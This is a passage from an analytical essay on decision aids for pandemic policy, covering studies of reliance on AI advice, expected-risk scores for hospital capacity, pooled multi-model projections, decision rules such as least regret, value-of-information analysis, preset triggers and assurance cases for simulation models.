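People can sometimes learn to correct for an overconfident adviser. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI system's answers were correct, using only its stated confidence. Among those whose AI system was overconfident, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62% at the start to 19% by the end.

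But each participant received 50 answers in about nine minutes, learned at once whether each was right, and faced an AI system that was always overconfident in the same way. Fifty weekly epidemic forecasts take almost a year, and the forecasts' errors may change during that time, as they did in Australia when omicron arrived. Decision makers may never learn whether advice about what would happen under a different policy was right.

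### Removing overconfidence or moving it

An aid can correct an expert's overconfidence only if its probabilities are better calibrated than the expert's and the expert gives them enough weight. The first condition is achievable, since the British experts surveyed in April 2020 gave ranges so narrow that even a moderately good aid could have improved on them. But nobody has shown that the Calgary network meets it. The network gives probabilities to two decimal places with no range, although the answer could double or halve depending on assumptions that users cannot see. An expert who would have said "somewhere between a quarter and a half" might read 48.92% and become more certain without having learned anything. The overconfidence would then lie in the program's tables, where it is harder to question than in the expert's judgement.

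The people who most need an aid may be the least likely to use it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants who disagreed with an AI system adopted its answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own answer and 36% of the time when they were most confident. That analysis was exploratory and included only 27 people, but *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites a larger study by He and colleagues in which people who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. The same program could therefore lead a hesitant official to trust its answer too much while having no effect on an overconfident one.

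## Aids built around the decision: risk measures, pooled models and preset rules

The Calgary engineers' network for the aircraft carrier estimates how many of the crew would catch the virus under a given set of precautions. The captain would still have to decide which precautions to order and how much infection is too much. Other researchers have designed aids around the decision itself. These compare a short list of options against a stated goal, such as keeping the number of patients within hospital capacity, and use the epidemic model to estimate which option is more likely to fail to meet it, and by how much.

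### Scoring the risk of missing a target

Wiggins, Varughese and colleagues (2025), in *The decision uncertainty toolkit*, adapted methods that health economists use to compare policies. The user sets a threshold D, such as the number of hospital beds, and runs an epidemic model N times for each policy, with different inputs each time. If Oₙₜ is the number of patients in hospital on day t of run n, then

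expected risk = (1/N) × Σₙ Σₜ max(Oₙₜ − D, 0)

The program counts the patients above capacity each day, adds up these counts over the whole period and averages the totals across the runs. For a minimum target, such as a number of vaccinations, it counts the shortfall instead.

The toolkit's invented example has 750 beds and covers 200 days. Policy A closes schools and Policy B makes masks compulsory.

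| | A: close schools | B: compulsory masks |
|---|---|---|
| Average peak number of patients | 767 | 781 |
| Runs that exceed capacity | 49% | 53% |
| Expected risk | 3,862 | 3,267 |
| Change in expected risk compared with no action | −91.5% | −92.8% |

The measures that modellers usually report rank A and B differently. A has a lower average peak and slightly fewer runs above capacity, but B has fewer patient-days in hospital (the daily number of patients summed over the whole period), averaging 39,809 against 48,393 for A. B also has the lower expected risk, because patient numbers rise and fall faster under B, so hospitals spend less time overloaded.

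The usual measures also don't show how bad an overload could be. In the toolkit's example, A had a 2.5% chance of exceeding capacity by 783 beds or more, but subtracting capacity from its average peak gives an overshoot of only 17 beds. This is because runs with spare beds cancel out runs with too few. Suppose one run peaks at 450 patients and another at 1,084. Their average peak is 767, but the second run leaves 334 patients without a bed, so the average overshoot across the two runs is 167. Expected risk avoids this mistake by counting a run with spare beds as zero.

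Wiggins and colleagues consider the raw scores hard to interpret and recommend giving the percentage change from doing nothing. But the percentages for A and B, −91.5% and −92.8%, look almost the same, although B's expected risk is 15% lower than A's. The raw score is measured in patient-days above capacity. If a typical patient stays for ten days, A's score amounts to about 390 entire hospital stays without a bed and B's to about 330. A hospital manager could probably picture that more easily than either percentage.

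The score assumes that a guaranteed overshoot of 10 patients is as bad as an even chance of 0 or 20, and that an overshoot of 1 patient for 100 days is as bad as one of 10 patients for 10 days. Hospitals don't work like that. An overshoot of 20 patients for 50 days and one of 500 patients for two days both score 1,000, but a hospital might cope with the first by postponing operations, while in the second people would die in corridors. Wiggins and colleagues suggest recalculating the score at other thresholds. At a threshold of 1,000 beds, the long, mild overload would score zero and the short, severe one 500. They also warn against relying on the score alone or comparing scores from different models.

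A bigger limitation is that the score doesn't count anything below the threshold. A policy that kept 749 of the 750 beds full for 200 days would have the same expected risk, zero, as one that kept the hospital empty. The score also leaves out the harm from closing schools.

The team gathered feedback at workshops in early 2024 with nine modellers and, separately, seven decision makers from provincial and federal agencies in Canada. The decision makers were interested in the standard written descriptions and in the charts of patient numbers over time. The daily bands in those charts can hide the height of the peak, though the toolkit also has a separate chart of the peak. Workshops like these can make an aid clearer but can't establish whether it improves decisions, and the team did not run a controlled test.

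### Seventeen models of one reopening

All the runs in the toolkit's example come from one model. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, instead asked 16 groups with 17 models to estimate what would happen over the next six months if the same county reopened its nonessential workplaces at different times. They described a typical American county of about 100,000 people that had closed early and had recorded 180 COVID-19 cases and six deaths by 15 May 2020.

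| Option | Reduction in median infections, compared with reopening at once | Median days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed for six months | 82% | 184 |
| Reopen when new cases fall below 5% of their peak | 66% | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 46% | 96 |
| Reopen at once | – | 0 |

Each group submitted a full set of probabilities for every option and outcome. The organisers then showed everyone the results without names, so that nobody would defer to a famous team. An independent facilitator led a discussion, and the groups submitted revised projections.

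The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings while leaving real scientific disagreements in place. In the first round, the groups disagreed about how many days workplaces would be closed, even under the option of keeping them closed throughout, because they had started counting from different dates. In the second round, they all agreed on the number. An official who saw only the first round could have mistaken this misunderstanding for a scientific disagreement.

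The organisers averaged the groups' probabilities with equal weights. In the pooled results, staying closed ranked best on infections, deaths, peak hospital demand and the chance of another outbreak, and reopening immediately ranked worst. The individual models mostly gave the same ranking, although their estimates varied widely.

This agreement is weak evidence that the models were right. The options run from the strictest to the loosest, and almost any model in which closing workplaces reduces contacts will rank them in that order. The agreement therefore seems less surprising than Shea and colleagues suggest. They call it unexpected, given how little anyone knew about the measures at the time.

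The organisers had hoped that waiting for cases to fall to 5% of their peak before reopening would protect health nearly as well as staying closed, with far fewer days of closure, but it did not. Judging by the medians, a county that waited for the 5% mark instead of reopening two weeks after the peak would prevent roughly 290 infections for each extra day of closure. Staying closed beyond that mark would prevent about 140 for each extra day. The county, not the modellers, has to decide whether preventing 140 infections justifies another day of closure.

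The pooled probabilities also showed a difference in risk that the medians did not. The chance of needing more than the county's 200 hospital beds was 11% if the county stayed closed and 34% if it reopened two weeks after the peak in cases, even though the median peak in hospital patients was similar either way.

An official who consulted only one team would typically have seen a range less than half as wide as the pooled range (both measured by the middle 50% of results). The individual teams weren't necessarily overconfident, because the pooled range could have been too wide.

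Shea and colleagues checked the projections against 84 counties of similar size that kept stay-at-home orders until mid-November. These counties had a median of 48 deaths, and the middle half had between 27 and 71. The pooled projection for staying closed had a median of 73 and a middle half from 12 to 228. The models got the rough scale right, but the range that should have contained half of the counties probably contained far more. Shea and colleagues reply that the counties experienced only some of the courses the epidemic could have taken. That is reasonable, since the counties all went through the same national epidemic, but it also means that they provide far fewer than 84 independent tests. Because all of them stayed closed, the comparison also can't test the ranking of the options.

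The final results were ready on 17 July, two months after the imaginary county had to choose. The organisers suggest using first-round results for an interim decision, but even those took a month. The groups were volunteers, mostly unfunded, and each typically spent about 64 hours on the work. The American scenario hub, which grew partly out of this exercise, later produced two emergency rounds on omicron just over two weeks apart, so a standing network of modellers can work much faster.

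### Errors that all the models share

Pooling models shows where they disagree but can't reveal a mistake they all make. In the reopening exercise, every group received the same county data and was told to assume closed schools, little travel and no contact tracing. Discussion between rounds spread useful data and ideas, but it may also have made the groups' remaining errors more alike. Anonymity protects a group from deferring to its most prestigious member, but not from a false belief that all its members share.

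*On the Meaning of Uncertainty for Ethical AI* (Bird, Williamson and Leonelli, 2023) demonstrates a way to allow for errors that models share. In December 2021, a team at the University of Exeter had four statistical models of the omicron variant's spread in England. The team sent each model's results to the government's modelling group and left that group to combine them. Bird and colleagues later asked the team's principal investigator to judge how closely the models resembled one another and how closely they tracked reality. The investigator sorted the models into three classes and put the correlation between classes at about 0.75 for most regions. The method also adds a separate term for what all the models miss.

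If the errors of the 17 reopening models were that strongly correlated, averaging the models would reduce the typical error by only about 13%.

Bird and colleagues' method requires someone to state how far to trust the models, so the result depends on that person's judgement. The investigator had expected 400 omicron cases in London on 8 December. After taking the model results into account, the adjusted estimates for the three classes ranged from 966 to 1,067. The combined estimate was higher than any of them, at 1,125, because the investigator had assumed that the real number would vary more than the models' estimates did. The investigator made these judgements from memory in 2023, so the exercise only illustrates the method. During an emergency, the allowance for shared errors would be a guess by someone who would probably overlook many of the same things the models left out.

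### Choosing when the models disagree

An official who averages the results of several models must decide how much weight to give each, and may have no good basis for doing so. *Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis* (Berger, Berger and colleagues, 2020) explains what decision theorists offer in this situation, using the example of a government that can close schools for up to 20 weeks and has three models of the effect.

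In one model, based on influenza, children do most of the spreading, so each extra week of school closure helps as much as the last. In another, based on earlier coronaviruses, children hardly spread the virus and closing schools achieves nothing. In the third, closure helps a lot at first and then less and less. Berger and colleagues invented a formula for the net benefit under each model. The table shows the results for three possible decisions.

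| Decision | Children spread it most | Children hardly spread it | Closure helps at first | Weighted average (10%, 80%, 10%) | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep schools open | 10 | 90 | 60 | **79** | 10 | 40 |
| Close for 10 weeks | 40 | 80 | 80 | 76 | 40 | **10** |
| Close for 20 weeks | 50 | 50 | 60 | 51 | **50** | 40 |

If an official is 80% sure that children hardly spread the virus and splits the remaining 20% equally between the other models, keeping schools open gives the best average result. Under the worst-case rule, the official ignores these probabilities and chooses the decision with the best worst-case result, which is to close schools for 20 weeks.

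Regret is the difference between what a decision achieves and the best that was possible under the model that turns out to be right. If schools stay open and children turn out to be the main spreaders, the benefit is 10 when it could have been 50, so the regret is 40. The least-regret rule is to choose the decision whose largest regret is smallest. Here that means closing schools for 10 weeks, which is never more than 10 units short of the best choice. The economist Charles Manski explains in *Forming COVID-19 Policy Under Uncertainty* (2020) that he has mainly used this rule in his research.

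The averaging rule also gives a closure of 10 weeks if the three models have equal weight. Berger and colleagues describe two rules that fall between averaging and the worst case. One counts bad results more heavily than good ones and gives about 12 weeks. The other considers several sets of weights, plans for the least favourable set, and gives about 13 weeks.

The worst-case rule favours a long closure here only because the example treats the harms of closing schools as known. If the models also disagreed about how much children are harmed by missing school, the worst result might come from closing, and the rule could recommend keeping schools open. Caution therefore doesn't always mean more restrictions. Berger and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is also sensitive to extreme models. A single alarming model can determine the decision, however implausible it is.

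Because the rules recommend anything from no closure to 20 weeks, an official could decide first and then find a rule to justify the decision. Berger and colleagues suggest something similar, in which officials decide in the usual way and then check whether they could defend the decision with a formal rule. This might catch an incoherent decision, but with so many rules available, few decisions would fail the check. In Chicago Booth's *How to Make Rational, Transparent Pandemic Policy*, Lars Peter Hansen, who co-wrote the study, argues that the choice of rule should reflect the priorities of the policymaker and the public. Officials could show more convincingly that it does by naming their rule before they see the models' results.

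Manski also proposes that a government could assign places at random to different policies, then move more of them to whichever policy works best. This would limit the damage from any one bad policy and produce evidence about each policy's effects. However, infections cross boundaries, so a town that kept its schools open could distort the results in the town next door, and parents might not accept having their children's schooling decided at random.

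### Deciding what to find out first

Sometimes an official can find out more before choosing. Value-of-information analysis estimates how much better the choice would then be. Let V(a, m) be the benefit of option a if model m is right, and let pₘ be the probability that it is right. Then

value of perfect information = Σₘ pₘ × maxₐ V(a, m) − maxₐ Σₘ pₘ × V(a, m)

The first part is the average benefit if the official learns which model is right before choosing. The second is the best average benefit without that knowledge. In the school example with equal weights, an official who knew the right model would get 50, 90 or 80, an average of 73.3. Without that knowledge, the best choice is 10 weeks, which averages 66.7. Perfect information is therefore worth 6.7 units, and a study would not be worthwhile if its expense and the harm done while waiting for it added up to more than that.

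Information has value only if it might change the choice. The infection estimates from the models in the reopening exercise differed enormously, but an official who cared only about infections would have kept workplaces closed under almost any of them. Learning which model was right would have had almost no value for that official. It would have had more value for an official who also wanted to reopen workplaces, because the decision would then depend on how much closure improved health.

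*Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* (Li, Ferrari and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to 37 published models of Ebola. The options were to reduce transmission in the community, improve hospital care and isolation, or make burials safer. The study also tested 27 combinations of assumptions about how much effect a given amount of money would have on each. The table shows the results for a simulated population of 10,000.

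| Budget | Expected cases with the best choice on current knowledge | Cases avoided by resolving both uncertainties | Cases avoided by knowing the right model | Cases avoided by knowing what the money achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,829 | 343 (18.7%) | 185 (10.1%) | 206 (11.3%) |
| Medium | 881 | 366 (41.5%) | 296 (33.6%) | 115 (13.1%) |
| High | 621 | 356 (57.3%) | 326 (52.6%) | 30 (4.8%) |

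Li and colleagues' conclusion that information is especially beneficial when budgets are large holds only for the percentage of cases avoided. The number avoided hardly changes, and the percentage rises because a larger budget leaves fewer cases to avoid.

Their more useful finding is that the budget affects what is worth studying. When money is short, learning what each measure achieves in practice is worth slightly more than learning which model is right, but when money is plentiful, learning which model is right is worth about ten times as much. A health agency that always focuses its research on the biology of the virus may therefore be studying the wrong thing when funds are short.

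These numbers are upper limits, because no study provides perfect information. They also depend on invented relationships between spending and effect. Seventeen of the 37 models included neither hospitals nor funerals, so the team had to estimate the effects of the measures from the fuller models. The calculation also leaves out the harm caused by delay. When infections double every week, they grow about sixteenfold during a month of research.

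### Acting on preset triggers

Governments can also set triggers in advance, committing to a specific action when a measurement crosses a threshold. Officials then need current data more than a long-range forecast, and businesses know what to expect. According to PreventionWeb's *Reopening under uncertainty*, many American states linked reopening to case counts, the share of tests that were positive, or hospital capacity. Austin, Texas, based its staged alerts on the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions. The amount of testing affects admission counts less than case counts, but admissions lag behind infections.

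A trigger based on hospital admissions has to be well below capacity because admissions lag behind infections. Suppose people enter hospital ten days after infection, infections double every five days, and restrictions stop that growth immediately. Admissions will still quadruple in the ten days after restrictions begin, so a city that can admit 80 patients a day must act when admissions reach 20 a day. If a new variant doubles every three days, admissions will rise about tenfold, to 200 a day, even if the city acts at 20. Setting a trigger still requires a model, but modellers can do the work before the emergency, and officials can revise the trigger when the virus changes.

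A trigger can also be impossible to reach. In the first round of the reopening exercise, one option was to reopen when new cases fell to 1% of their peak. In a county that peaked at ten reported cases a day, that means fewer than one case a week. In several of the models, cases never fell that low, so the option was effectively the same as staying closed, and Shea and colleagues raised the threshold to 5%. A government that had announced the 1% rule without simulating it might have unintentionally kept workplaces closed indefinitely.

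Vague wording also causes trouble, and all the groups found the official guidance from which the exercise took its options hard to interpret. The organisers eventually defined "two weeks after the peak" as the first day on which the seven-day average of reported cases had been below its maximum for at least 14 days and had fallen on at least ten of them (a week without any new cases could replace the ten days of decline). A county official could apply that definition without knowing whether cases had peaked for good, which nobody can tell on the day itself.

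Neither reopening rule in the exercise provided for closing workplaces again, although the pooled projections showed another outbreak after any reopening. A workable plan also needs a trigger for restoring restrictions. The analysis described by PreventionWeb stress-tested California's reopening plan and searched for strategies that performed well under uncertainty and that no alternative beat on every goal. Such a test can show that a trigger fails under conditions its designers had not considered, but only if the testers include those conditions.

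### Writing the argument down

In British defence, nuclear power and rail, engineers who build dangerous systems must produce an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim about safety to the evidence for it. *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models* (Habli, Sujan and colleagues, 2020) proposes assurance cases for epidemic models that guide policy.

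The document would set out the simulation results, the scientific claims based on them and the policy claims based on those. It would give separate arguments that the simulation is trustworthy, that its results support the scientific claims, and that the scientific claims justify the policy once costs, laws and ethics are considered. Habli and colleagues sketched part of such a case for Imperial's Report 9. They found that the report contained policy claims but no argument from the science to the policy.

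They also point to the report's assumption that 30% of hospital patients would need critical care, meaning invasive ventilation. This was a significant overestimate, partly because "critical care" in many other countries includes less invasive treatment. With a written case, a doctor might have seen the definition and corrected it. Someone might also have checked the age of the scenario that Vallance showed in October 2020.

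Habli and colleagues present a simplified example, not a trial. A full case could take longer to write than a fast epidemic allows, and a neatly structured argument can make a weak model look sound. The parts describing how the software works and how it was tested could be written before an outbreak, leaving only the new data and assumptions to add.

### Who sets the threshold

All these aids require someone to decide what counts as a bad outcome. A limit of 750 beds depends partly on a judgment about which patients should wait, because a hospital can free more beds by cancelling operations. The payoffs in the school example put illness, death and lost education on one monetary scale, so someone has to set a price for each. Shea and colleagues measured economic harm only by the number of days closed, and they admit that this is crude.

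If ministers don't supply these values, modellers will have to, and they may not notice that they are making a political choice. Manski criticises Report 9 on similar grounds, because it recommended suppression after explicitly setting aside the economic consequences. The Imperial team said these could be enormous but did not estimate them.

This is a good objection to hidden thresholds but a weaker one to thresholds in general. An official who decides by instinct also has a level of harm in mind that they would consider too much, and nobody else can examine it. *A risk-based decision framework for policy analysis of societal pandemic effects* proposes asking different stakeholder groups about their preferences and building the answers into the analysis. There may be no time for that during a fast-growing epidemic, so a health agency would do better to start beforehand.

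Officials can often compare policies without deciding exactly how much each threshold or outcome matters. Wiggins and colleagues suggest calculating expected risk at several thresholds and for several outcomes, such as hospital demand and deaths, and showing the results in one table. If compulsory masks have a lower expected risk than school closures at thresholds of both 750 and 1,000 hospital beds, and for deaths as well, officials don't have to agree on which measure matters most. If the ranking changes from one measure to another, ministers can see from the table which measures they need to debate.

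### Comparison with an ordinary briefing

These aids address choices that officials face, so they are more likely to be useful than the Calgary network. But their developers have mostly demonstrated them without measuring how they affect decisions. Wiggins and colleagues collected opinions about their toolkit. Shea and colleagues checked projections against deaths, and reported that their collaborators at CDC considered the exercise strong and timely evidence. Li and colleagues analysed a past epidemic. None of the three studies compared officials who had the aid with officials who received an ordinary briefing.

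A good briefing may already provide most of the benefit. A civil servant could tell a minister that masks are slightly more likely than school closures to leave hospitals overfull, but for a shorter time. The minister would then understand the main result of the toolkit's example, and why the two measures of risk disagree, without seeing a score.

The toolkit would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could give some officials the usual summary of two policies and others the toolkit's output, then ask each official to choose a policy and explain the choice. For at least one pair of policies, the score should be misleading. For example, one policy could leave hospitals 500 patients over capacity for two days, and the other 20 patients over capacity for 60 days. The first has the lower score, 1,000 against 1,200, but most hospital managers would presumably prefer the second. If officials with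 the toolkit chose the first just because its score was lower, the toolkit would have led them to over-rely on a score instead of a forecast.
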